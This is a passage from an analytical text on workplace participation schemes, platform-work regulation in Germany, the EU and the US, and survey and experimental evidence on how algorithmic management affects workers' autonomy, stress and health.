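People who still work at Meta may not learn from the case whether a low token count is safe, because arbitration is confidential. Christine Webber, a civil rights and employment lawyer, told Reuters that a worker who proved in arbitration that a system discriminated would have "no way of sharing that information with other employees".

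## Surveys, forums and councils run by employers

Every day, Amazon also asks the employees who distrusted its promise about token counts what they think of their work. This survey is a participation scheme, a way for workers to give views on decisions about their work or share in making them. Other schemes range from suggestion boxes to councils with elected members. Sirianni stresses in *Worker Participation in the Late Twentieth Century* that the motives behind these schemes have varied as much as their forms.

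Surveys, forums and councils can help an employer control work without anyone giving an order. If a warehouse manager wants the night shift to start at nine instead of ten, a survey can show how many people would mind and in which departments, so the manager can calm the angriest team before it starts a petition. A meeting where staff hear the reasons and have their say can make the new time seem fair, even if the manager chose it weeks earlier. Staff who have a forum may also see less need for an independent union, although American law limits employers' freedom to set up a substitute for one.

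A meeting with workers can improve a manager's decision. If a warehouse picker points out that the last bus arrives at ten past nine, the manager can start the shift at quarter past, and both sides are better off. A meeting is less likely to change the decision when the workers' gain would be the employer's loss, because the manager can listen and then go ahead as planned.

### Ramsay's cycles of control

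Ramsay (1977), in *Cycles of control*, traced British participation schemes over more than a century and argued that they came in bursts, when managers felt workers were challenging their authority. The bursts included profit-sharing plans in the late nineteenth century, joint industrial councils around the end of the First World War and production committees during the Second. In his view, managers offered participation to secure compliance and lost interest once the challenge had passed. He rejected the usual account that participation grew as capitalism became more humane.

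Managers don't have to be especially cunning to support a works council only while strikes are likely, because a simple cost calculation can lead them to do so. In a hypothetical example, a strike would cost a firm £1 million and has a 10% chance of happening each year. A works council that halves that chance saves an average of £50,000 a year, so it is worth having if it costs £40,000 a year. If unemployment then rises and the chance of a strike falls to 2%, the council saves only £10,000 a year, and the finance director will question whether to keep it.

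Ramsay saw part of a cycle himself. He began his doctoral research in 1971, when politicians agreed that workers would have to play a greater part in running factories. In his finished thesis, *Participation for whom?* (Ramsay, 1981), he noted that the debate had declined markedly, particularly since Labour lost the 1979 election. He also warned that most accounts of participation schemes came from managers or their consultants and had "a strong flavour of public relations exercises".

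British employers introduced team briefings, quality circles and other new schemes in the 1980s, when unemployment was high and unions were losing members. Ramsay's theory predicts that interest in participation should have been at its lowest then. Peter Ackers and colleagues made this objection in a 1992 paper, *The Use of Cycles?*, and pointed to other reasons for the schemes, including competition over quality and managers' own careers. A defender of Ramsay can reply that the new schemes mostly dealt with individuals and small groups, and so helped employers bypass weakened unions. The defender can then still argue that participation serves control, but has to give up Ramsay's claim about when employers introduce it.

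Another objection is that an employer's motive doesn't determine what a scheme does. A safety committee set up purely to head off a strike may still get a guard fitted to a dangerous machine. Even so, in *Participation and Democracy at Work*, a review of a book that revisited the argument, Koukiadaki (2005) ranked Ramsay's paper among the most significant contributions to the study of industrial relations.

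### Teams that police themselves

Workers can also hold each other to the employer's aims. James Barker's *Tightening the Iron Cage* (1993) studies a small American circuit board maker that replaced its supervisors with self-managing teams in 1988. Team members agreed to do whatever it took to ship orders on time. Over the next few years they turned this into strict rules about attendance and effort, and applied them to newcomers who had not helped write them. Barker called this "concertive control" and thought it was tighter than the old hierarchy, because a worker could sometimes avoid a supervisor but not a whole team.

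The machinists at Allied also policed each other, but they restrained people who worked too fast, whereas Barker's teams went after people who turned up late or did too little. Both groups wrote their own rules, so knowing that workers made a rule tells us little about whose interests it serves. Cooney (2004), in *Empowered self-management and the design of work teams*, similarly argues that "empowered" teams have little to do with autonomy and mostly get employees to regulate themselves within a system that management directs. This goes further than Friedman's responsible autonomy, since colleagues take over some of the supervising.

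Quality circles, small groups that met to solve production problems, were less effective as a form of control. They spread from Japan to American and British firms around 1980, and many had lapsed by the end of the decade. In a 1991 study of British companies, Stephen Hill attributed much of the failure to the circles' position outside the normal chain of command, which gave middle managers little reason to support them. This lack of support makes it hard to describe the circles as a well-designed means of controlling workers.

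Lean production, the system Toyota developed for making cars with little spare stock or time, made suggesting improvements part of workers' jobs. How this affects workers depends on what happens to the time their suggestions save. Suppose six workers on an assembly line each have 60 seconds to do 60 seconds of work, and their ideas cut the work to 50 seconds each, or 300 seconds in all. They could then rest for ten seconds in every minute, or the company could remove one of them and give the other five a full 60 seconds of work again.

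At NUMMI, a Californian car plant that General Motors and Toyota ran jointly from 1984, workers timed and redesigned their own jobs. Paul Adler, who studied the plant, thought this had made the work more efficient and more acceptable to the workers. Mike Parker and Jane Slaughter, writing for union activists in 1988, called the same approach "management by stress". NUMMI's workers had a union contract and a company commitment to avoid layoffs, so they could suggest ideas with less fear of losing their jobs as a result.

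### Amazon's questions and boards

Amazon said in a company filing that its daily survey, Connections, reaches every employee on a computer, a workstation device or a hand scanner. Its 2025 sustainability report counts more than 1.5 million responses a day, or about one for each employee. The company pays for the survey and chooses the questions. Amazon's *Employee Engagement* page says that answering is optional and that managers see results for the team, not for individuals. Some warehouse workers may doubt this when the question arrives on the scanner that times their work.

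Connections began in warehouses, and Amazon expanded it to its offices in 2015, soon after a *New York Times* exposé of the company's culture. Fortune (2015), citing Bloomberg, reported that a team in Seattle would collect the confidential answers and send leaders a daily summary, and might ask employees to discuss their answers. The timing resembles one of Ramsay's bursts, though here the challenge came from a newspaper.

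Nine years later, Del Rey (2024) reported in *Amazon often says its employees are satisfied* that many employees doubted the results because colleagues didn't answer honestly. Some feared that their manager could work out who had said what. Others said managers coached them on what to answer, and one said a manager "regularly bullies us to give better scores". Some employees also held back criticism to protect a manager they liked. Amazon replied that it forbids managers to influence answers, that it hides the results of teams with fewer than four members, and that most of its staff find the survey useful.

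The four-person rule offers limited protection. If all four members of a team answer negatively, the manager knows what each of them said, and if only one does, the manager may well guess who it was from a recent complaint.

Small amounts of caution can also change the results a lot. If 60 of 100 workers are satisfied and half of the other 40 give the safe answer, the survey shows 80% satisfaction. If that half skip the question instead, it shows 75%. The results are also used outside the team. Del Rey notes that Amazon has cited Connections results against reports of unhappy staff, and that Jeff Bezos cited them when discussing unionisation in his last shareholder letter as chief executive. Employees' answers about their managers may therefore be used to argue against a union.

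Workers have more say over what is discussed on the Voice of the Associate boards and their digital version, MyVoice, where they can post complaints, suggestions and questions for site managers to answer. Amazon counted more than 210,000 submissions in 2021 and reported nearly 1.4 million comments on MyVoice in its 2025 report. More comments could mean more trust, more problems or more sites using the tool. By the end of 2025, Amazon also had about 150 Associate Forums, in which employees chosen by their colleagues meet site management to discuss topics such as shift schedules and working practices.

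Amazon cites a cheaper health plan as a result of employee feedback. For 2026, the weekly price for an American employee without dependants fell from $7.60 to $5, a saving of $135 a year, with $5 charges for a visit to a family doctor or a mental health appointment. If all 51,000 people who enrolled would otherwise have paid the old price, the cut costs Amazon about $7 million, or 0.06% of the $11.3 billion it spent on benefits in 2025. The change helps warehouse workers, but an employer competing for staff might have made it anyway. A slower required picking rate would be much better evidence that feedback influences Amazon's decisions.

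### Communities on crowdwork platforms

Crowdwork platforms give online tasks, from labelling pictures to designing logos, to large numbers of self-employed people who never meet. Many platforms run forums and chats. Gerber (2020), in *Crowdworker\*innen zwischen Autonomie und Kontrolle*, studied 15 platforms in Germany and the United States through 19 interviews with platform staff and 13 with workers. Gerber also used a survey of 1,131 workers on a partly different set of platforms.

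The forums were useful. One worker said that on a platform where she couldn't talk to colleagues, the company answered her emails after the project had ended, whereas on another platform people often helped each other. In the survey, 58% of those doing small routine tasks and 69% of those doing larger projects disagreed that they were often left alone with problems. But workers who answer questions in a forum do unpaid work that a help desk would otherwise have to do.

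Some platforms also count "community engagement" towards a worker's reputation, which affects access to jobs. A designer on one of them treated it as a chore: "I like 20 things, make ten comments, done" (quoted in German by Gerber). The platform could show clients a lively community, and the designer got a better score, even if nobody had exchanged a useful idea. On other platforms, workers check each other's tasks. One worker compared this to having a new boss every day, but without being able to talk to them.

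Many of these platforms let workers complain, but about half of the workers doing small tasks said they could get a rejection of their work reviewed only sometimes or not at all. No platform gave workers' ratings of clients as much power as the ratings workers received. Even so, only about one in ten of the workers whose platforms ranked them called the ranking unfair. Gerber takes such answers as a sign that platforms win workers' consent. However, some platforms distributed the survey themselves, and people who had been shut out or had quit in disgust were presumably less likely to see it.

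*Community building on crowdwork platforms* (Gerber, 2021) compares platforms that controlled their communities tightly with those that controlled them fairly loosely. Workers interacted more under looser control, but none of the forums seemed to give them more power. Where workers organised themselves, they did so largely to cope with the system. *Brave New Digital Work?* (Gerber and Krzywdzinski, 2019) had already described community building as one of the ways platforms secure commitment and control performance. Both studies rest on 15 platforms and 32 interviews, so they should not count as separate confirmation.

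### Agreements between platforms and unions

The Independent Drivers Guild in New York falls between a company forum and a union. Uber and a regional branch of the Machinists union set it up in 2016, with financial support from Uber. The Guild met Uber's managers regularly and helped drivers to appeal against deactivation, but it couldn't bargain over pay. The union agreed not to call strikes or campaign for employee status during its five-year deal with Uber. Rivals at the New York Taxi Workers Alliance regarded the Guild as a company union.

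Yet the Guild pressed for things that Uber had resisted. It campaigned for a tipping option, which Uber added in 2017, and for a minimum rate of pay, which the city's taxi regulator adopted in 2018. The Alliance had also fought for better pay, so it's hard to tell how much credit each group deserves. In both cases, the drivers could appeal to a regulator, whose power over Uber probably mattered more than the regular meetings.

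After losing a long court case in Britain, Uber reclassified 70,000 drivers as "workers", a status with some employment rights. It then recognised the GMB, a large general union, in 2021. The Institute for the Future of Work notes that critics attacked the recognition deal because it had no mechanism for bargaining over pay. Uber also continued to calculate the minimum wage only on the time drivers spent on jobs, not the time they spent waiting.

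Deliveroo's *GMB Union Deal* announced in May 2022 that the GMB union would bargain over pay for more than 90,000 riders, consult on benefits, health and safety, and represent members in individual disputes. ESM Magazine reported that Deliveroo would guarantee a pay floor and discuss it with the union each year. The floor may have changed little at first, because riders were already getting at least the minimum wage plus costs while on an order, and the company said most earned more.

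The agreement also recognised the riders as self-employed, which suited Deliveroo. The Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain (IWGB), a smaller union that had gone to court to win riders more rights, criticised the deal, according to Lancaster University's *Will 'historic recognition' union deal deliver for Deliveroo riders?* The GMB had exclusive bargaining rights, International Employment Lawyer reported, so the IWGB could not bargain alongside it. A platform that faces two unions can benefit from signing with the one that asks for less. The GMB could answer that riders gained a negotiator at once, instead of waiting for the outcome of a court case they might lose.

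In October 2026, the Spanish unions CCOO and UGT agreed improvements in working conditions for more than 8,000 Uber Eats riders and called for urgent talks on a full collective agreement, according to El Español's *CCOO y UGT acuerdan mejoras laborales para más de 8.000 'riders'* (2026).

### Workers who help to design the software

Workers can also take part earlier, by proposing what the software should do before it is built. Researchers call this participatory design. For example, many of the Budapest couriers wanted a limit on the distance of each ride, which courier software could include. Participatory design can reveal problems that engineers would miss, but the system's owners still decide whether to build what the workers propose.

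In *Rebalancing interests and power structures on crowdworking platforms* (2016), Al-Ani and Stumpp surveyed crowdworkers and held an idea contest on the design platform jovoto, with support from the German union ver.di. In *Algorithmic Management Reimagined For Workers and By Workers* (2022), Angie Zhang and colleagues asked American ride-hailing drivers to rethink the features that governed their work. Both projects produced proposals, but neither gave workers a way to make a platform adopt them.

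A design is more likely to be used if workers don't need the platform's permission to use it. *FairFare* (2025), by Dana Calacci and colleagues, describes a tool that researchers built with a drivers' union in Colorado. It collects drivers' trip records and estimates what share of each fare the company keeps. The union used it to gather more than 76,000 trips from 45 drivers over 18 months. Organisers said the results helped them shape and pass a state transparency law, but they were judging their own campaign, and 45 drivers are too few to represent a whole state. The tool did not change how Uber or Lyft allocated trips.

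### Five tests of a participation scheme

Five questions help to judge whether a scheme gives workers any power or mainly collects their opinions:

- *Independence:* Can workers choose and remove their representatives, and could the body survive if the employer stopped paying for it?
- *Information:* Do workers get figures that would let them check what management tells them?
- *Agenda:* Can they raise a subject that the employer would rather avoid?
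- *Power to block:* Does anything happen if they say no?
- *Protection from reprisal:* Can someone criticise management without risking their work?

Amazon's channels and the Deliveroo agreement give quite different answers.

| Test | Amazon's surveys, boards and forums | Deliveroo's agreement with the GMB |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Amazon runs them, though colleagues choose the forum members | The union is separate, but Deliveroo chose which union to recognise |
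| Information | Survey results go to managers | Access to pay and order data is not among the main announced terms |
| Agenda | Amazon writes the survey questions; workers can raise their own topics elsewhere | Pay every year, plus benefits, health and safety |
| Power to block | Managers reply and then decide | The union can refuse a pay offer, but has only consultation rights on other matters |
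| Protection from reprisal | Confidential answers and a rule against pressure, which some staff distrust | The union can represent members in disputes |

Amazon does best at letting workers add to the agenda, since a picker can use MyVoice to ask for a slower rate. But the manager can refuse, and the scheme gives the picker no way to appeal. The forums may give such a request more weight if several departments make it together.

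Deliveroo's riders have a stronger position on pay than on the future of their jobs. In October 2026, a riders' union called the company's trials of delivery robots "disappointing" (TechRadar, *Deliveroo should invest in human riders not robot couriers, union says*). A right to consultation would let a union make that complaint directly to the company as well as in the press, but would not let it stop the company from using robots.

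The value of the power to refuse depends on whether a union will use it. The GMB has used it at Evri, a British parcel company that recognised the union in 2019. In June 2026, more than 6,000 couriers voted on a pay offer and almost 97% rejected it, according to Morning Star's *Evri drivers to discuss potential strikes after thousands reject pay offer*. The GMB had recommended rejection for the first time since 2019, and it planned to discuss industrial action with the couriers. Three months later, Jones (2026), in *New pay and conditions deal for Evri workers*, reported a two-year agreement with higher earnings and more holiday, which the GMB urged its members to accept. Jones describes it as a deal for thousands of "employees", so it may not cover all the couriers who voted in June.

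## Participation that workers can enforce by law

Deliveroo could choose whether to recognise a union and which one, but German employers have to deal with a works council if their staff elect one. Staff can do so in any private workplace with at least five permanent employees, and the employer has to pay the council's costs. On some subjects the council has codetermination, a legal right to agree to or block management's plans.

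### How a works council can hold up software

Section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act lists these subjects, including the introduction and use of technical devices "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". Since the 1970s, the Federal Labour Court has taken this to cover any device suited to monitoring, whatever the employer bought it for. A scheduling program that records who finished late is therefore covered, even if no manager plans to check the records.

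Suppose a warehouse's managers want to install a leaderboard. They have to tell the council about the plan, and the council can ask what the software records. If the software uses AI, the council can bring in an expert at the employer's expense. Since 2021 the employer has not been able to argue that the expert is unnecessary, although the two sides still have to agree on the person and the fee. The council might then accept team scores but refuse individual ones. If talks fail, either side can go to a conciliation board, which has equal numbers from both sides and a neutral chair. The board's decision is binding. If management switches the leaderboard on before the dispute is settled, the council can ask a court to stop it.

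The council can't refuse forever, and the chair may side with the employer, but delay costs the firm money. If each month without the leaderboard costs €20,000 and the board would take six months, waiting would cost €120,000. Management is better off dropping the individual scores unless they are worth more than that. Amazon's managers face no such cost when they turn down a request on MyVoice.

Section 87 also covers working hours, piece rates and bonuses, including the amount paid per unit. A platform that employed its riders in Germany would probably need the council's consent to offer them a quest, unless a union agreement already settled the matter.

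### Three disputes in German courts

In 2013 a Red Cross blood donation service in Germany opened a Facebook page where visitors could post comments. Some complained about the staff, who wore name badges, and the works council wanted the page taken down. In December 2016 the Federal Labour Court ruled that the service could keep the page but needed the council's agreement before letting visitors post on it directly. The ruling matters beyond Facebook because public comments about an identifiable employee closely resemble the customer ratings that platforms collect.

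The same court stopped a performance system altogether in April 2017. An insurer wanted to count its claims handlers' work continuously and compare each person's figures with their colleagues'. A conciliation board had approved the system, but the central works council challenged the approval. The court found that such constant monitoring intruded too far on the employees' personal rights.

In January 2024, a works council lost a case in Hamburg to stop a manufacturer from letting staff use ChatGPT. The employees used private accounts in a browser, so the employer couldn't see what they did. Token dashboards like those at Meta and Amazon do record each person's use, so a German works council would have a strong claim to a say over them.

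Fewer than one in ten eligible private workplaces in Germany has a council that could bring such a case, according to surveys by the Institute for Employment Research. Those that do are mostly large, however, and employ roughly two-fifths of the staff at eligible workplaces.

### The EU's rules for platforms

Self-employed drivers can't elect a works council. The Platform Work Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024) gives some of them rights. It applies to companies that use automated systems to organise work for customers who request it, so it doesn't cover an ordinary warehouse. Two people under much the same automated control may therefore have different safeguards, as Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* points out.

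A platform has to tell people in writing which automated systems it uses, what data they rely on, how much weight the main factors carry and how a worker's behaviour affects the result. This would have helped Domingo, who suspected the app of holding back the last ride before his bonus. If closeness to a bonus were a main factor in who got the next ride, the company would have to disclose it. He still couldn't inspect other drivers' dispatch records, so he would have to trust the company's disclosure.

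Only a human being may suspend or close an account. The platform has to give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. The staff who oversee the software must have the authority to overrule it, not just confirm its decisions, and the platform may not punish them for overruling it.

Workers' representatives can demand information and consultation before a platform introduces an automated system or changes it substantially. They can bring an expert of their choice, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country has to pay for the expert. But they only have a right to be consulted, so they have much less power over the software than a German works council does.

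| Right under the directive | Employees | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Information about automated systems | Yes | Yes |
| Human decision on closing an account | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation and review of decisions | Yes | Mostly; separate EU rules cover "business users" |
| No use of data on emotions, private chats or time off the app | Yes | Yes |
| Protection from undue pressure | Yes | No |
| Consultation on new systems, with an expert | Yes | No |

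The rights in the last two rows bear most directly on bonuses and games, and they depend on employment status. The directive is meant to make that status easier to establish. Where the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls the work, the law must presume that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.

This could reward platforms for managing through bonuses. A company that never orders anyone to work on Friday evening, but moves drivers who refuse too many trips to a lower pay level, will say that it does not direct anyone. The preamble partly addresses this argument by stating that a platform can exert control through punitive measures or other pressure.

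The preamble also says that platforms should not rely on workers' consent, in the legal sense, to process their personal data, because these workers "often do not have a genuine free choice". Even the legislators, then, regard tapping "accept" as poor evidence of agreement.

### Could a quest be undue pressure?

Under the directive, platforms may not use automated systems in a way that "puts undue pressure on platform workers or otherwise puts at risk" their safety and health. The directive doesn't define undue pressure, and the rule is too new for courts to have settled what the term means.

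A platform's lawyer would probably stress the words "or otherwise", which suggest that the rule concerns pressure severe enough to endanger someone. On that reading, a countdown isn't unlawful merely because it is annoying. A rider's lawyer could reply that, according to the preamble, software intensifies work by raising the pace, shortening the gaps between tasks and extending working hours. Quests and next-trip offers can do all three.

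A bonus of $60 for 20 trips in a week would probably be lawful, since most full-time drivers can earn it without losing sleep. Foodpanda's top bonus in Budapest, for 50 deliveries in a day, took couriers 12 to 16 hours and would be much harder to defend. EU law on working time entitles employees to 11 hours of rest in every 24, which leaves 13 for work. Even without breaks, a courier who averages more than 15.6 minutes per delivery can earn the bonus only by giving up some of that rest. An employed courier would have a good case against such a bonus, but the rule doesn't cover self-employed couriers.

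Whether a countdown is objectionable depends largely on when it appears and what happens if it runs out. Giving a driver fifteen seconds to answer a request is a safety risk in traffic, and the risk grows if not answering lowers an acceptance rate that protects the driver's pay. Drivers would have little to complain about if the app waited until the car had stopped and did not count unanswered requests against them.

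### Which countries had adopted the directive

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that all but four missed the deadline. Haász (2026) named the four in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans, and a few already had laws that met parts of the directive.

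Official records confirm that some of this came late. Eurofound's *All initiatives* dates Italy's adoption to September. Lithuania's parliament voted only on 1 December, according to ELTA's *Seimas pritarė siūlymams, kaip gerinti darbo platformose sąlygas*, and 15min's *Nuo sausio* reports that the changes take effect in January. So couriers may have to wait for their new rights even in a country that met the deadline.

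The delay matters because a directive binds governments and can't by itself create duties for a private company. A rider in Germany can't sue a platform for undue pressure until German law contains the rule. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) lists Germany among eight countries that had not published a draft law. The EU's Court of Justice can fine late governments, as it did in 2025 when it fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistle-blowers, but the money doesn't go to the people who went without protection.

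Older laws give workers some leverage. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo had unlawfully cut riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for using automated systems to dismiss drivers.

### The global treaty

In June 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions set labour standards, adopted Convention No. 193 on platform work (ILO, *International Labour Conference ends with adoption of the first Convention*, 2026). Delegates approved it by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026).

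ILO Convention No 193 covers self-employed workers as well as employees, and requires transparency and a way to challenge automated decisions such as deactivation. Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193* (2026) explains that the convention binds only countries that ratify it. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *From invisibility to protection* notes that the convention doesn't settle the debates over pay, social protection or employment status.

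### The American ban on company unions

American law, by contrast, forbids employers to set up certain bodies. Section 8(a)(2) of the National Labor Relations Act (1935) makes it unlawful for an employer to dominate a labour organisation or support it financially. A labour organisation includes any committee in which employees take part and that deals with the employer over grievances, pay, hours or working conditions. Congress wanted to get rid of the company unions that firms had created to keep independent ones out.

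The leading modern case concerns Electromation, a maker of electrical parts in Indiana with about 200 employees and no union. After staff protested against changes to pay and attendance bonuses, the company set up five "action committees" in January 1989. Management put its own people on each committee and chose the subjects, which included absenteeism, pay progression and the bonus scheme. A few weeks later the Teamsters union asked for recognition. In 1992 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, ruled that Electromation had unlawfully dominated the committees. A federal appeals court upheld the decision two years later.

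Many employers thought the ban also ruled out useful cooperation. In 1996 Congress passed a bill to relax the ban, but President Clinton vetoed it. A company may run a suggestion box, and under the Board's 2001 decision about the can maker Crown Cork & Seal, it may let a committee make decisions itself. Somewhat oddly, it risks breaking the ban if the committee can only make proposals on working conditions, which managers then accept or reject. An American employer would therefore run a considerable legal risk by copying Amazon's Associate Forums, which discuss shift schedules with managers.

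The Act excludes independent contractors from its definition of an employee. A forum made up only of contractors therefore isn't a labour organisation, and a platform may fund it, choose its members and write its agenda. The Board's legal office concluded in 2019 that Uber drivers were contractors. On that view, the ban did not apply to Uber's financial support for the Independent Drivers Guild, and drivers who organised against Uber had no protection from retaliation under the Act. Massachusetts in 2024 and California in 2025 passed laws that let ride-hailing drivers unionise and bargain while they remain contractors.

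### Rights, concessions and consent

Burawoy would not have expected legal rights to end manufactured consent, since he saw Allied's grievance procedure as one of its sources. German law offers some support for his view, because it requires the works council and the employer to cooperate in good faith and forbids them to take industrial action against each other, though unions can still strike. If a council signs an agreement on a leaderboard, managers can tell workers who object that their own representatives approved it.

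Defenders of codetermination usually reply that a right to block also changes what workers get. The insurer's claims handlers escaped the count whether or not the case improved their view of their employer. But this doesn't refute Burawoy, who thought that consent at Allied rested on real concessions such as the wage floor. The two sides disagree more about how much workers gain than about whether they gain, and the evidence on pay is rather discouraging for codetermination's defenders.

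Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied one form of legally enforceable participation in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021). Until August 1994, German law reserved a third of the supervisory board seats for workers, even in small stock corporations. A reform then dropped this requirement for new small companies but kept it for existing ones. Comparing companies founded shortly before and after the change, they found no effect on wages or on workers' share of the firm's income. Workers with a third of the seats can be outvoted, so this result provides little evidence about the effects of a works council with a veto over bonuses.

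*Voice at Work* (2021), by Jarkko Harju with Jäger and Schoefer, studied representation closer to the shop floor in Finland. It examined a 1991 law that gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation on boards or advisory councils, and a 2008 extension of workplace representation. Productivity rose slightly after the 1991 law, but wages, job security and health improved little or not at all. Interviews and surveys suggested that these bodies mostly helped workers and employers share information. A sceptic would predict roughly this result from consultation without a veto, and the EU directive also relies on consultation.

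Control over monitoring looks more promising. Virginia Doellgast, Ines Wagner and Sean O'Brady, in *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* (2023), studied call centres in Germany and Norway where unions and works councils won limits on how managers could use software to monitor and discipline staff. The workplaces had strong representation, and a handful of cases can't show what happens in a typical one. Still, the legal right probably contributed, because the limits covered uses of software that section 87 lets a council block.

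Employers can also avoid a council by subcontracting the work. Lieferando, a German delivery platform that employed its riders directly and had works councils, announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 2,000 jobs and pass deliveries in some areas to outside firms. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, support a ban on such subcontracting in food delivery. The upper house of the German parliament has also suggested requiring platforms to employ their riders directly, and Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) reports that the government is considering it. Without such a rule, subcontracted riders could deliver for the same app but have no vote for the council that negotiates over it.

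## What workers report about autonomy, stress and satisfaction

European lawmakers restricted automated management partly because they thought it could damage workers' health. Researchers have asked tens of thousands of workers how they feel under it. Their answers suggest modest harm on average, worst where software directs tasks and sets their pace, along with some clear benefits. The large surveys can show that monitored workers feel worse, but not that monitoring is the reason. Experiments are better at identifying the cause, but there are few of them.

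### Uber, taxi and limousine drivers

Norlander, Jukic and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Technological Supervision on Gig Workers*, studied how an app affects drivers by comparing them with drivers who work without one. They first surveyed 50 Uber and taxi drivers. The Uber drivers felt more controlled by the organisation they drove for. The two groups did not clearly differ in how much they enjoyed the work, how far they did it for its own sake, or how well it met their psychological needs.

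But people choose which of these jobs to take. Suppose newcomers to driving notice every rule and rate the control over them at 6 out of 7 wherever they work, while veterans rate it at 4. If eight in ten Uber drivers are newcomers and eight in ten taxi drivers are veterans, the average rating will be 5.6 among Uber drivers and 4.4 among taxi drivers. Uber will look much more controlling, even though each driver would give the same answer at either firm.

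Norlander and colleagues ran an experiment with 79 limousine drivers who sometimes also drove for UberBlack, Uber's luxury service. They randomly assigned each driver to answer questions about how they felt when driving either for Uber or for their limousine company. Because all the drivers did both jobs, the answers could not differ merely because the two firms attract different people.

Drivers who answered about Uber reported more enjoyment and more "market control", which in research on organisations usually means control through prices and competition instead of orders. They were no more motivated, and the work met their needs no better. Norlander and colleagues concluded that the large differences between Uber drivers and established drivers come from who takes which job, and that the platform itself has only a modest effect.

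This is a reasonable reading, but it depends on combining two studies of different trades. Uber may feel much the same to a limousine driver, who already takes bookings from a company, but the app might be a bigger change for a taxi driver who picks people up on the street. The sample also left out limousine drivers who had tried UberBlack and given up on it. If half the drivers answered about each job, a study of this size would often miss a moderate effect on motivation. Still, enjoyment rose while motivation did not, much as the consenting players in Mollick and Rothbard's sales contest felt better but sold no more.

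### A Chinese warehouse where a machine gave out the work

Bing Bai, Hengchen Dai and co-authors ran a 15-day experiment with the Chinese company Alibaba for *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (2022). They randomly assigned warehouse workers to get their picking lists either from a machine that supposedly used an algorithm or from a human distributor. The same rule determined the lists for both groups.

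Workers who dealt with the machine rated the process fairer by about one standard deviation, a very large gap for a survey answer. A typical worker in this group rated it fairer than roughly five in six of the other workers did. The machine group also picked about 16% to 18% more efficiently, and the effect lasted beyond the first day.

A likely reason is that a machine cannot favour friends, which seniority rules were meant to stop foremen from doing. The experiment varied only who seemed to be handing out the tasks, so it provides little evidence about ratings, speed targets or changing pay.

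People seem to like software less when it judges them. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes five studies in which participants reported lower status and more negative emotions under algorithmic management. In some of the studies, people took live instructions and feedback from a manager built on GPT-3, an early language model.

### Monitoring, scheduling and ratings across Europe

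Experiments like these cover one workplace or a short task, but *The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems* (Müller, Danailova and colleagues, 2026) used a random telephone survey of 27,242 workers in the EU, Norway and Iceland. In spring 2022, interviewers asked workers whether their organisations used digital devices to monitor them, allocate tasks or shifts automatically, or have third parties rate their performance. They also asked about health problems in the past year that work had caused or made worse.

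The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. An asterisk marks a result that isn't statistically significant.

| Health problem | Monitoring | Automatic tasks or shifts | Ratings by third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress, depression or anxiety | 1.11 | 1.02* | 1.06* |
| Overall fatigue | 1.12 | 1.03* | 1.03* |
| Headaches or eyestrain | 1.09 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| Muscle, bone or joint problems | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.09 |

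These differences are small. About 28% of all respondents reported stress, depression or anxiety. An odds ratio of 1.11 would raise a 28% chance to about 30.5%. Each additional ordinary stressor, such as time pressure or bullying, had an odds ratio of 1.85, which would raise the same chance to about 42%.

Müller and colleagues held time pressure and lack of autonomy constant, so their figures probably leave out part of the harm. If software makes people hurry, and hurrying makes them anxious, comparing only people who are equally rushed removes that part of the effect. On the other hand, anxious workers may be more aware of being watched. The same doubt applies to *The impact of perceived algorithmic management on employees' physical and mental health*, which attributes part of the link with poor health to frustrated autonomy but measures algorithmic management by employees' perceptions.

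The 2022 survey had no question about points or bonuses, but the European Commission's 2024–25 survey covered points and prizes. *Algorithmic management and working conditions in Europe* (Mariscal De Gante Martin and Villani, 2026) used the later survey and found that algorithmic management was associated with less autonomy, less freedom to take breaks and more stress. Lost discretion and more intense work were most strongly linked to software that directed how workers did their tasks or how fast. Conditions tended to be worse for workers subject to several practices at once.

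In this survey, Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues report very weak average correlations between the amount of digital monitoring and employees' autonomy (−0.07) and stress (0.04). Squaring the first figure gives about 0.005, so monitoring accounts for about 0.5% of the variation in autonomy.

About 7% of EU workers, many of them in transport and mining, had software that tracked them physically and directed their work. They reported more stress and less autonomy. Another 9%, most often in finance and insurance, had software that monitored their activity and evaluated them, and their working conditions were not significantly worse. Being evaluated by software may bother workers less if they can still decide how to do their jobs, but finance and transport jobs differ in many other ways that could explain the result.

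### Do institutions soften the effects?

*Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026), which uses the Commission's survey, found the links with worse job quality almost entirely in central and eastern EU countries. Results in western countries were generally neutral. The paper's explanation is that western labour market institutions, which would include unions and works councils, protect people from the worst uses of the software.

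Müller and colleagues' results fit this less well. They found that algorithmic management had broadly similar links with health across countries, except for accidents. It was associated with a higher accident risk only in Greece and in Sweden, which has some of the strongest unions in the world. The two surveys covered different outcomes in different years, so they don't directly contradict each other, but it is far from settled whether institutions make a difference.

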